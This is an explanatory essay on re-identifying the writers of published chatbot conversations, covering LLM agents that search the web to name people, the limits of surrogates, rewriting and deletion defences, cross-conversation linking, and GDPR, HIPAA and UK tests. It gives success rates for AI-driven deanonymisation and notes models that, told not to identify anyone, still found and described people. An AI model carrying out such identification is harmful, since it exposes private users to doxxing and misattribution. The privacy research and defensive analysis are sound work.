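Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model, settings and web search access, excluding search results from r/IAmA. The best five identified 47.0 to 48.3 percent of the people. Two of these used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so an attacker doesn't depend on a company that could block the request.

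Three models could still identify 15 to 28 percent of the people without searching the web, because the models had learned about those people in training. Deleting a web page therefore doesn't always protect the person it describes. When a model could search, the main difficulty was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the model gave the correct answer 91 percent of the time.

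Identification rates varied widely by occupation. In their high-confidence answers, the models identified 51 percent of professors on average but 6 percent of actors. A university page and a list of publications can single out a professor, while many actors share the same film credits.

These results describe people who chose to be public, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. A night nurse with no public profile would be harder to find. But an entry in a breeders' directory may be enough to identify Maria, because an attacker needs only one page that connects her name to the dog.

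### When the details are false

Wen and Li also tested what happens when a program replaces jobs, towns, hobbies and similar details with false ones. They used 143 of the 822 interviews and 12 of the configurations.

| Treatment of the interviews | Share of characters changed | People identified, average of 12 configurations | People identified, best configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
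| Names, places and similar entities masked with Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking with Presidio helped only a little because Wen and Li had already removed the names, and most of the remaining clues were in ordinary phrases. A phrase that combines a job, a project and a period of years contains few words that a name detector would mark.

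In the third condition, a language model replaced each identifying detail with a plausible false value of the same type. This is the closest test of broad substitution, in which a publisher changes Maria's job, town and hobby as well as her name. The replacement cut the average by more than half, but at least one configuration still identified 99 of the 143 people.

In this test, the language model that replaced the details had the list of facts behind each interview to help find them. A publisher of real conversations has no such list (the same problem as in RAT-Bench), so broad substitution would probably protect people less well than it did in this test.

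The sample also included only people whom at least one configuration had already identified, so the 34.2 percent is the share of identifiable people who remained identifiable. The share among ordinary users would be much lower. If the rate of 99 in 143 applied to the 43 verified matches in Anthropic's dataset, about 30 of the 1,250 participants (2.4 percent) would remain identifiable.

The false details failed partly because the program sometimes changed a detail in one passage but left it in another. Several reasoning models also treated the contradictions as transcription errors and kept the candidate whom the other details supported. If the program turns Maria's sheepdog into a terrier but leaves a later remark about herding trials, a model may rely on that remark instead.

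### The celebrity experiment

The celebrity test that Osborne and colleagues cite comes from *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation* (Patsakis and Lykousas, 2023). It used 1,080 short descriptions of celebrities written by 200 volunteers. A masking program had replaced names, places, dates, numbers and other details with labels. GPT-3.5 identified the celebrity from 72.6 percent of the masked texts on its first guess. In an earlier study, human readers identified the celebrity from 26.4 percent of the same texts.

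Patsakis and Lykousas then filled the labelled gaps with surrogates from Faker, including false cities and occupations. Given the same prompt, GPT-3.5 either repeated the surrogate name or answered that the person seemed to be fictional, in one case because a ten-year-old could not be married with two children.

When they told the model that the personal details were false, it named the right celebrity on the first guess for 50.4 percent of the texts. The 69 percent that Osborne and colleagues cite includes second guesses. (Patsakis and Lykousas print the count behind that figure as 75, but 69.4 percent of 1,080 is 750, so a zero is probably missing.)

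Famous people are the easiest to identify, because a model's training data mentions them many times. GPT-3.5 would not have identified Maria. But in 2023 it had to be told that the details were false, while several of the reasoning models in AgentDoxx detected this without being told. A publisher can't count on surrogates to mislead newer models for long.

### Naming the wrong person

An attacker may also link a conversation to the wrong person. If a stranger accuses a woman of confessing to theft or an affair in a chatbot conversation, she can't easily prove that someone else wrote it. The real writer may not know about the accusation, or may prefer to stay silent.

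Lermen and colleagues give a formula for an attacker's precision, here the share of its answers that are right:

precision = π·r / (π·r + π·w + (1 − π)·g)

Here π is the share of writers the attacker could find. For those writers, r is how often the attacker names the right person and w is how often it names a wrong one. For the other writers, g is how often it still names someone.

Suppose a dataset has a million conversations, each by a different person, and 3.4 percent of the writers are findable, as in Anthropic's interviews. An attacker names half of the findable writers correctly and 5 percent wrongly, and also names somebody for 2 percent of the writers who aren't findable. This gives 17,000 correct names and about 21,000 wrong ones, a precision of 45 percent. If a more careful attacker names somebody for only 0.1 percent of the writers who aren't findable, and the other rates stay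 the same, there are about 2,700 wrong names and precision is 86 percent.

AgentDoxx showed a similar difference. For the six strongest configurations with web search, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names they suggested were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the names they gave with high confidence. An attacker who acts only on high-confidence names can therefore be dangerous to the people it correctly identifies, while one who acts on every name mostly endangers people it has wrongly identified.

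High confidence doesn't rule out a wrong identification. Wen and Li repeated their searches for 72 candidates from Anthropic's real interviews, most of them named with high confidence in the first pass, and 30 failed. Some of the 30 may have been correct, but anyone who ran the search once and posted the names online would probably have misidentified several people. In AgentDoxx, when a model had the right person's name in its search results but gave another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time.

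False details can make this worse. Suppose the publisher changes only the breed of Maria's dog, to another that is equally rare. With the assumed shares, the country should have about 1.4 night nurses who breed the new dog, so the chance that at least one exists is roughly three in four. An attacker who overlooks the size of the town could find that nurse and blame her for Maria's conversation. Wen and Li likewise argue that redirecting an attacker to somebody else moves the harm instead of removing it.

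### Replacing details or making them broader

A publisher that wants to protect people from linkage has to change the indirect identifiers, which current substitution software often can't do. BRATsynthetic can replace one profession with another, but Osborne and colleagues note that it can't replace a unique description such as "governor's wife" or the details of an unusual accident. Such details don't belong to any category with a list of substitutes.

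Replacing a detail with a broader description is often better than replacing it with a false one. If "I breed a rare sheepdog" becomes "I breed dogs", and one person in 500 breeds dogs, about 27 night nurses in towns of that size match the description instead of 0.03. If the publisher also removes the size of the town, about 1,360 match. Both changes leave the message true and still explain why Maria bought a kennel heater, and neither points to another breeder.

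A publisher can systematically generalise the indirect identifiers in a table of data. A rule called k-anonymity requires every combination of them to apply to at least *k* records, so the publisher merges ages into bands and towns into regions until the table meets the rule. Lermen and colleagues point out that the rule was designed for structured databases. A conversation has no columns, so the publisher can't count how many people share a detail such as "breeds a rare sheepdog" until a person or program recognises it as an identifier.

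### Rewriting the text

Some researchers ask a language model to rewrite the whole text, but simple rewriting doesn't help much. When Patsakis and Lykousas had GPT-3.5 anonymise the original celebrity descriptions, it could still identify the person in 68.3 percent of its own versions. In AgentDoxx, paraphrasing the masked interviews lowered the average from 62.0 to 45.9 percent. A paraphrase keeps the facts that attackers search for.

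Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, designed a more thorough method called AURA. It works in four steps.

1. A model with web search lists the details that could identify this particular person, in addition to eight standard ones such as age, occupation and income.
2. A model tries to infer these details from the text and rewrites it to hide them, repeating this until it can infer nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds.
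3. The program compares the rewritten text with the original to find the passages that changed, and removes those passages from the original.
4. A model writes several sets of replacements for the gaps. The program rejects sets that are too specific, where it can, then picks the one that reveals least, using the loss of useful information to break ties.

The test used 53 real interviews from Anthropic's dataset that an earlier attack had linked to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. This standard is looser than the one used for the 43 verified matches. Three attackers with web search then tried to identify the people again.

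| Method | People still identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 |
| An earlier rewriting method based on language models | 10 to 12 |
| AURA | 0 to 7 |

To measure how much information was lost in rewriting, Li and colleagues counted the pairs of facts a reader could still recover. Each pair connects something about the person with something they said, such as being a teacher and worrying about students' use of AI. AURA kept 72 to 76 percent of the pairs. Losing about a quarter of them would matter in a study of how teachers use chatbots, but much less in training a model to write polite emails.

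AURA's results are the best of any rewriting method here, but they come from a small test. Even with no successes in 53 attempts, the attackers' true success rate could be as high as about 6 percent, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence. The attackers were GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, and some of the models in AgentDoxx are newer and stronger. Anyone can save a published dataset and try again with later models, so a method has to withstand those too.

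### Removing the passages that attackers use

A publisher can also attack its own data before release and cut the details the attack relied on. Wen and Li recorded their agents' searches and findings, and a language model used these records to mark the passages that had revealed people's identities. The team then trained a small model (7 billion parameters) to mark such passages in new interviews without running an attack.

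Deleting the passages that the small model marked reduced the average on the 143 interviews from 75.1 to 35.1 percent, about as much as replacing details with false ones did. The deletion result is more realistic because the method did not use the list of facts behind each interview. But deletion removed 2.64 percent of the text, while the false details changed only 0.85 percent. Paraphrasing the marked passages reduced the average to 48.4 percent.

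The small model found only 52 percent of the passages that the larger one had marked. It was trained on interviews with public figures about AI at work. Conversations about a divorce or a rare illness contain different identifying clues, and the model would need training on those.

A full attack on every conversation would be expensive. A million attempts would cost about $500,000 at Li's price of $0.50 each, or $1 million to $4 million at the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid. A publisher could attack a random sample to estimate the risk and use a small model for the rest. Each web search during an attack also sends details of a private conversation to a search company.

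Instructions given to the attacker's own software could provide some protection. When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, the average fell to 21.6 percent. But the models still found the person's name during their searches in 44 percent of cases, and some described the person in detail while withholding the name. A publisher can't control these instructions, and an attacker can leave them out.

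### Keeping the conversations private

Lermen and colleagues note that the only generally effective defence against re-identification in structured data was to withhold the data, and they suggest reconsidering the release of text in the same way. A company can still let outsiders study conversations without releasing them.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial of this approach with research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the questions for every conversation, and a program clustered similar answers, dropped clusters with too few users, and returned descriptions and counts. Anthropic's staff checked every description before sharing it with the researchers, who never saw the conversations themselves.

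Anthropic then asked a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude usage, with more available, and identified nobody. It did connect one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. One team working for two weeks can't prove that the method is safe, but the team had much less information than a transcript would have given it.

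Keeping the text private makes the research harder. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the text. To reduce them, the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check Claude's answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories for conversations from Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing.

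The trial therefore depended on a public dataset of real conversations. If every company kept all its conversations private, outside researchers would have none to test their questions on. A small public collection, with rare details replaced by broader descriptions and every conversation read by a person, could meet that need while the rest stays private.

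## Linking one person's conversations to each other

Maria mentions her job, her town and her dogs in a single message about a card dispute, but people more often spread such details over months. Suppose she had asked in March about sleeping after night shifts, in April about life in a town of 40,000 and in June about her sheepdogs. With the shares assumed for the card dispute, each conversation alone would fit many Americans.

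| Conversation | Detail | People in the United States who fit |
|---|---|---|
| March | Nurse working nights | 680,000 |
| April | Town of about 40,000 people | 6.8 million |
| June | Breeds this sheepdog | 680 |
| All three together | All of the above | 0.03 expected besides Maria |

An attacker can combine the details only after learning that one person wrote all three conversations. Knowing this also lets an attacker who identifies the writer of one conversation attach that name to the others. Suppose an attacker can identify the writer of one conversation in 200, and Maria has 30 conversations in the dataset, one of them about an abortion. If her conversations aren't linked, the attacker has a 0.5 percent chance of attaching her name to the one about the abortion. If they are linked, identifying her from any of the 30 is enough, and the chance rises to 14 percent (1 − 0.995³⁰).

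Ko and colleagues tested this kind of linking on masked ChatGPT logs from an internal group of at most 12 users. They gave an agent with web search 30 conversations together, without knowing which ones had the same author. The agent named one person by combining a location, a job, a research topic and dated events from different conversations, where no single detail would have been enough. The researchers confirmed that this person belonged to the group.

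Linking a person's conversations also makes it possible to imitate that person. For *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), researchers built simulators of individual programmers from their recorded sessions with coding agents. The researchers used the simulators only to evaluate the agents, but warn that others could use the simulators to imitate the programmers without their knowledge.

Replacing personal data with synthetic values leaves three ways to link a person's conversations: metadata released with the text, synthetic values that stay the same across a corpus, and the person's recurring topics and phrasing.

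### Metadata

The WildChat dataset, hosted on the website Hugging Face, includes fields for timestamp, state, country, browser details and hashed IP address. Zhao and colleagues counted 204,736 addresses behind about a million conversations, an average of roughly five per address. In *WildVis* (2024), a public tool for browsing the dataset, clicking a hashed address shows only the conversations from that address.

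Browser details help link conversations when the address changes. Zhao and colleagues used addresses and browser details to join separate turns into conversations, and found that some addresses changed partway through while the browser details rarely did. Timestamps alone can be enough. The dataset grew by about 2,700 conversations a day, fewer than two a minute worldwide, so two conversations a few minutes apart from the same small state probably have the same author.

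A hashed address does not reliably stand for one person. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied a later version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations. They dropped 3,099 addresses that had so many conversations, locations or languages that they looked like shared networks. Those addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations. If Maria's clinic has one address for all its staff, an attacker who identifies her could also mistake a colleague's conversation about stealing drugs for hers.

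### Surrogates that repeat across the corpus

If a program uses one replacement table for the whole corpus and the table changes Maria's name to Joanna Reyes, a search for Joanna Reyes brings up every conversation in which the program replaced Maria's name. Chatbot users seldom name themselves, but the names of people they mention can link their conversations just as well. Suppose several of Maria's conversations mention the same three relatives, who always appear as Paul, Lucy and Simon. If one person in 200 has each of the original names, about one in 1.3 million unrelated conversations about three people would contain the same trio.

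Keyed mappings create the same link, because they always turn a given phone number into the same code. Replacing an employer's name with the same surrogate every time also links Maria's conversations to those of her colleagues.

European data protection regulators have terms for these choices. According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, a person pseudonym stays the same wherever the person appears, a relationship pseudonym varies with the context, and a transaction pseudonym changes each time. A corpus-wide table produces person pseudonyms, while a separate table for each conversation produces something close to transaction pseudonyms.

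### Topics and phrasing

Even without metadata or shared surrogates, an attacker can compare what people ask about and how they phrase it. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat conversations by 7,955 users, separating the phrases people use to make a request from the request itself. Users settled on a limited set of phrases within a few conversations, and the ones they used early on recurred 5 to 50 times more often.

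In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tried to match prompts to their authors. They took 20 opening prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. Half of the prompts were shorter than about 100 characters. They trained a program on most of each user's prompts and had it guess who wrote the rest. It was right 64.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. When another program paraphrased the test prompts, accuracy fell to 42.9 percent. Replacing adjectives and adverbs with synonyms made almost no difference.

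Patel and colleagues attribute this mainly to habitual word choice, because a method that only counts words and word pairs reached 63.0 percent, while one based on meaning reached 52.4 percent. But word counts also reflect topics, so a program could recognise Maria's prompts because they name her dog's breed.

The 64.2 percent figure also depends on every test prompt belonging to a known user. When the program also had to reject prompts from unknown users, a threshold that accepted 1 percent of those prompts accepted only about 16 percent of the genuine ones. Repeated templates may also have made the task easier. Patel and colleagues filtered prompts by language, length and content type but not for repetition, and Hicke and Tomlinson found many prompts with identical templates in the later WildChat data.

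### PromptAnonBench

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, which concerns services that pass a user's prompts to a chatbot company without revealing who sent them. The company still sees the text, and it may have earlier conversations from the same person's named account. The paper's benchmark, PromptAnonBench, has over 175,000 conversations from WildChat and *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions in which programmers work with coding agents.

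The researchers sorted each dataset by date, treated the newest quarter as anonymous, and gave the attacker some or all of the older conversations, labeled by author. The attacker used a model to turn each conversation into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for similar texts. In the simplest attack, the attacker attributed each anonymous conversation to whoever wrote the known conversation with the most similar embedding. If the match was too weak, the attacker assumed that the writer was not among the known authors.

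The false acceptance rate is the share of strangers for whom the attacker wrongly assigns at least one conversation to a known user. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but causes the attacker to miss more true matches. The table gives results at a false acceptance rate of 10 percent.

| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3,989 | 172,509 |
| Users | 146 | 25,357 |
| Test users whose earlier conversations the attacker had | About 30 | About 500 to 1,500 |
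| Share of these with at least one conversation correctly matched | 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| Same share for random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

The 50 to 75 percent figure applies when the attacker has conversations from right up to the start of the anonymous period. Matching became harder as the gap between the two grew, but it still worked much better than random guessing. Giving the attacker more old conversations didn't always help, because it also increased the number of possible authors.

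Pham and colleagues also had programs group the anonymous conversations by author, without linking them to known users. For each conversation, the researchers measured the share of its group that had the same author and the share of that author's conversations that were in the group. The averages of these shares, combined like precision and recall, gave scores of about 0.45 to 0.6 for SWE-chat and 0.4 to 0.5 for WildChat. Simple baselines, such as random groups, scored 0.1 to 0.3. This test is closer to the situation of someone who downloads a published dataset and has no earlier conversations to compare it with.

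### Why rewriting and placeholders barely helped

The publishers of both datasets had already removed names and similar identifiers, and Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, links, user names and project names from the coding sessions. The match rates are therefore for conversations that had already been masked.

The team then tried further defences. One program rewrote every message in a formal style. Another replaced people, organisations, projects and places with numbered placeholders such as [PERSON_1], and removed emoji, signatures and unusual capitals. Neither substantially reduced the share of users matched. A third method randomly resampled every word. The attacker still matched about 40 to 50 percent of the SWE-chat users, even though a language model judged more than half of the resulting conversations unusable.

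Pham and colleagues didn't test realistic surrogates. Surrogates would probably prevent linking no better than placeholders, since both leave the topic and most of the wording unchanged. Using the same surrogate for a value in every conversation could make matching easier.

The researchers' own defence adds a final message that makes the conversation seem to be about something else. It lowered the grouping scores more than the other defences did, but it hardly changed the share of users matched, and an attacker who notices the added message can delete it.

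### How far the figures apply to a published dataset

A chatbot company already has its users' earlier conversations. A stranger who downloads a dataset would need to get them elsewhere, for example from a leaked chat history or conversations a user shared under their own name. An employer or former partner with access to Maria's account would also have hers.

The match rates also count a user as re-identified after a single correct match, so users with more conversations are more likely to be counted. If each conversation had an independent 5 percent chance of a match, the chance of at least one match would be about 10 percent for a user with two conversations and 64 percent for a user with 20. SWE-chat has 27 conversations per user on average and WildChat has seven, which may explain part of the gap between their match rates.

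A programmer may also return to the same software for weeks, so a match between coding sessions may reflect the project more than the person's way of writing. WildChat is therefore the better guide to ordinary chats, although somebody who keeps asking about one rare illness or court case may be as easy to link as a programmer. The 60 percent rate measured in SWE-chat is also imprecise, because with about 30 people it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 42 to 75 percent.

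As with web searches, wrong matches outnumber correct ones when most people in the dataset are strangers to the attacker. With 1,000 known users and 10,000 strangers, the WildChat rates give about 100 correct matches and 1,000 wrong ones. A match by itself proves very little, but together the matches give an attacker a short list to check against other details.

### Removing user identifiers and timestamps

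Publishers can make it harder to link one person's conversations by leaving out the most obvious clues, which are addresses, browser details and timestamps. The released LMSYS-Chat-1M files have no timestamps or user identifiers. According to *RAW* (2026), a study of chatbot refusals, researchers using the dataset therefore can't adjust for changes over time or for several conversations by the same user.

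The second adjustment, which accounts for users who appear more than once, made the standard error 6.55 times larger in one group of WildChat conversations in *RAW*, where 76 percent of the conversations came from such users. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the group gave about as much precision as one 43 times smaller in which every conversation came from a different user. A researcher without user identifiers could easily mistake the habits of a few frequent users for a general pattern.

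Removing user identifiers does even more damage to studies of how people change. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024. The user population as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Without user identifiers, it would look as if people were learning to use the chatbot in more complex ways.

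A publisher can keep some of this information at lower risk. A random user number, unlike a hashed address, can't be reversed by trying every possible address. The publisher can give the order of a user's conversations instead of their exact times. It can also leave the user number off conversations about health, sex or crime, so that identifying Maria from her sheepdogs doesn't lead directly to the conversation about her abortion. But her other conversations would still be linked, and researchers could no longer study how often each user asks about their health.

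### One table for each conversation

If each conversation has its own replacement table, surrogates no longer link one person's conversations, but researchers can no longer follow a named person, such as Maria's manager, from one conversation to the next.

Using a separate surrogate table for each conversation works badly if the dataset keeps user identifiers, because an attacker can then compare names across one user's conversations. Suppose the software misses 3 percent of names and replaces the rest with surrogates drawn with equal probability from 1,000 first names. A name that appears once has a 3 percent chance of being real. If the same name appears in two of a user's conversations, the chance is about 50 percent when the misses are independent, because the software seldom draws the same surrogate twice. If the software always misses that name, as it might with a nickname, the chance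 is about 97 percent. Publishers who change surrogates between conversations should therefore remove the user identifiers too.

### Limiting the conversations per user

An attacker has less to match and combine when there are fewer conversations per person. Patel and colleagues ran their word-count method on all 1,034 users and measured how its accuracy depended on the number of prompts per user.

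| Prompts per user | Correct author chosen |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38.7% |
| 10 | 57.3% |
| 20 | 62.3% |

A limit of five conversations per address would make matching considerably harder but would not prevent it. It would also reduce the influence of very heavy users and automated programs. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped 3,099 addresses that averaged 218 conversations each. A limit of five would keep at most 15,495 of those 677,000 conversations.

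But limiting a dataset to five conversations per user would rule out most research on long-term use. Zhu and colleagues define core users as people with at least ten conversations over at least 15 days, so no one in the dataset would qualify. A publisher could release a limited version without user identifiers to everyone, and give approved researchers access to full histories inside a controlled computer system, as British hospitals do with their notes.

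Outsiders can't easily check findings from the restricted version. Hicke and Tomlinson reported their Copilot results only as averages over more than 200 users, and Microsoft can't release the conversations. To let others check their methods, they repeated the analysis on WildChat, where hashed addresses allowed them to follow users, and published the code and labels. They found that WildChat has far more expert users than Copilot, so the WildChat results may not hold for ordinary chatbot users.

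## Whether a substituted dataset is legally anonymous

Replacing names, leaving out timestamps and releasing fewer conversations per user all make it harder to identify Maria. Whether the resulting data is legally anonymous is a separate question. Data protection law doesn't cover anonymous data. If the data is still personal, a European publisher needs a legal ground for releasing it, such as the consent Anthropic relied on for its interviews, and has to handle requests to delete conversations. The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom use different tests, and Maria's message is more likely to count as anonymous under some than others.

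### The European test

The GDPR covers information about any identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, a publisher deciding whether a person is identifiable has to consider every means that it or anybody else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about IP addresses, the EU Court of Justice held that a means isn't reasonably likely if it is illegal, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant.

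The GDPR binds a publisher based in the EU even when the user lives in Ohio. If such a publisher releases Maria's message under the name Joanna Reyes, an attacker can ignore the name and search for nurses who breed that sheepdog. Searches like Li's take minutes and cost little. If a breeders' directory is online, somebody is reasonably likely to use this means of identifying Maria, so the message is still her personal data. If no public page connects her with the dog, the publisher has a much better case that the message is anonymous.

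A version that says only that a woman breeds dogs, without giving the size of her town, is far easier to defend as anonymous than one that changes her name but keeps the real details about her dogs.

Missed identifiers are a separate problem. If the software overlooks Maria's phone number, the conversation contains personal data even if her name was replaced. The parrot attack makes it hard for the publisher to argue that nobody would pick out the real number among the surrogates.

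The GDPR sets no acceptable percentage of identifiable people, and its test for anonymity applies to each person separately. If 99.9 percent of a million writers cannot be identified, the dataset still contains personal data about the other 1,000.

In a 2014 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities suggested checking whether somebody could single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. The mention of Maria's sheepdog singles her out. If each conversation carries a hashed IP address, as in WildChat, somebody can link her records even if no single conversation identifies her.

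### Why the replacement table matters

The GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A replacement table is such additional information. A publisher that can look up the surrogate name Joanna Reyes and find the real name, Maria Kowalczyk, still holds Maria's personal data, however well it guards the table. A secret key used to generate the surrogates has the same effect.

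Deleting the table that links real values to synthetic ones does not make the dataset anonymous while the publisher keeps the original conversations. The Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion on anonymisation reached the same conclusion about masked copies of data whose originals still exist.

### *EDPS v SRB*

For years it was unclear whether pseudonymised data counts as personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no access to the names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees EU institutions,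 that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

The court held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who can't undo the pseudonymisation and has no other reasonable way to identify people, such as checking the data against other sources. But the SRB could identify the writers, so it should have told them about Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not the data was personal for Deloitte. The court set aside a lower court's ruling in the SRB's favour and sent the case back.

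The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The court's reasoning would probably give these results for Maria's substituted message.

| Who has the message | What they could identify her with | Likely status in their hands |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher that kept the table | The table | Personal |
| A publisher that deleted the table but kept the originals | The unchanged sentences | Personal |
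| A researcher in a closed system without web access | The message and their own memory | Possibly not personal |
| Anybody who downloads the dataset | The breeders' directory and the rest of the web | Personal |

The publisher can't rely on the researcher's position when it posts the data online. The court also said that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to others who can identify the people in it.

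### EU proposals and guidance

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. Information would not be personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The Commission could also set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

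The change would make little difference to the detail about Maria's sheepdog, because the publisher can search the web as easily as anyone else. It would matter for details that only certain people recognise. If Maria complains about a mix-up on the ward one night, her manager may know who wrote it, but the publisher can't find out. Under the proposed wording, the publisher could argue that the complaint isn't personal data in its hands.

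In a joint opinion of February 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition. The Board's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, from January 2025, treat pseudonymised data as personal even when somebody else holds the key. This is hard to reconcile with the court's later judgment, and in December 2025 the Board began consulting on how to take account of the ruling. For now, a recipient without the key should rely on the judgment rather than the draft, and be ready to show why it can't identify anyone.

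### HIPAA: a list or an expert

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle records for them. It usually doesn't apply to a chatbot company, but it would if Maria's hospital ran a chatbot for patients and her message were part of a conversation about her treatment. The hospital could then de-identify the text in either of two ways under section 164.514 of HIPAA's privacy rules.

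Under the list method, known as Safe Harbor, the hospital must remove 18 types of identifier and must not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, but not those of friends.

| In Maria's conversation | On the list? | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Name, phone, card and passport numbers, staff link | Yes | Replaced |
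| Findlay, Ohio, if she mentions it | The city is, the state isn't | City replaced, or left if the software missed it |
| Exact date of a hospital visit | Yes, except the year | Shifted or replaced |
| Night nurse in a town of 40,000 | No | Unchanged |
| Breeds a rare sheepdog | Arguably, as a "unique identifying characteristic" | Unchanged |

The last item on the list covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. US health department guidance gives the example of a patient described as the current president of a state university. A rare sheepdog is less obvious, and software that looks for the other 17 types would leave it in. If a reviewer notices that the dog identifies Maria, the hospital has actual knowledge and can no longer rely on the list. According to the guidance, merely knowing about published re-identification research doesn't count as actual knowledge.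 A hospital that never looks for such details is therefore in a safer legal position than one that finds them and does nothing, although Maria is equally exposed.

The other method is expert determination, which requires someone with suitable statistical knowledge to conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is "very small", and to document the analysis. The guidance gives no number for "very small". An expert could measure how many identifiers the software misses and, as Wen and Li did, have an agent search for the writers of a sample of conversations. This method suits conversations better than the list, because the expert can take the dog into account and can accept a few leaks if the recipient is unlikely to exploit them, whereas a dataset fails the list method if the software misses one phone number.

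Under HIPAA, a hospital may keep a code that lets it re-identify patients if it doesn't derive the code from information about them and doesn't disclose how to reverse it. A random surrogate can meet this condition if the hospital keeps the replacement table secure, but a code computed from a phone number with a secret key can't. An expert could still approve a dataset that contains such a code. A dataset could be de-identified under HIPAA and still be personal data under the GDPR in the hospital's hands.

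### The motivated intruder

UK law has kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. In its anonymisation guidance of March 2025, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends testing data against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data but wants to identify one of them. The intruder can use the internet, libraries and public records, and ask people questions. The ICO doesn't assume the intruder has specialist skills such as hacking, or would commit a crime.

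Searching for nurses among breeders of Maria's breed of sheepdog takes no special skill, so her substituted message would fail the test if the directory of breeders is public. Three studies of the Anthropic interviews used agents that anybody can run. Language models have in effect made the ordinary intruder more competent, because someone who could not have matched research projects to publications can now use a program to do it. The ICO tells organisations to review their assessments as technology changes, and a 2023 test by a person with a search engine would be a poor guide to the risk in 2026.

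The test assumes that the person trying to identify Maria is a stranger, but a former partner who already knows about the dogs and the night shifts would recognise her without searching. The ICO expects organisations to consider people with such knowledge too, and whether they are releasing the data to the public or to a limited group.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The largest legal dispute over de-identified conversations is part of the US copyright case that The New York Times and other news organisations brought against OpenAI. They wanted users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. In October 2025 they asked OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and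 hand over only the conversations related to their articles.

Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang sided with the news organisations in *Order* (7 November 2025). She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with evidence, didn't adequately protect users. She told the parties to keep discussing further privacy measures.

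In its first objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that de-identification doesn't guarantee anonymity, and gave the AOL search logs as an example. It also pointed out that the news organisations themselves estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to their claims about copied articles.

Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December. She found that conversations without any copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission, because they show what else people do with ChatGPT. In a second objection, OpenAI (2025) said its software removed names, contact information and numeric identifiers. It was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code. OpenAI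 also complained that the court had refused to make the Times hand over its own staff's chat logs, which contained the same kind of information.

This software would presumably have replaced or blanked the name and numbers in Maria's message, and left the dog, the town and the night shifts. OpenAI's description supports its point that a cleaned conversation can still be private. It also shows that the judge's word "exhaustive" describes the number of conversations more accurately than the range of details removed.

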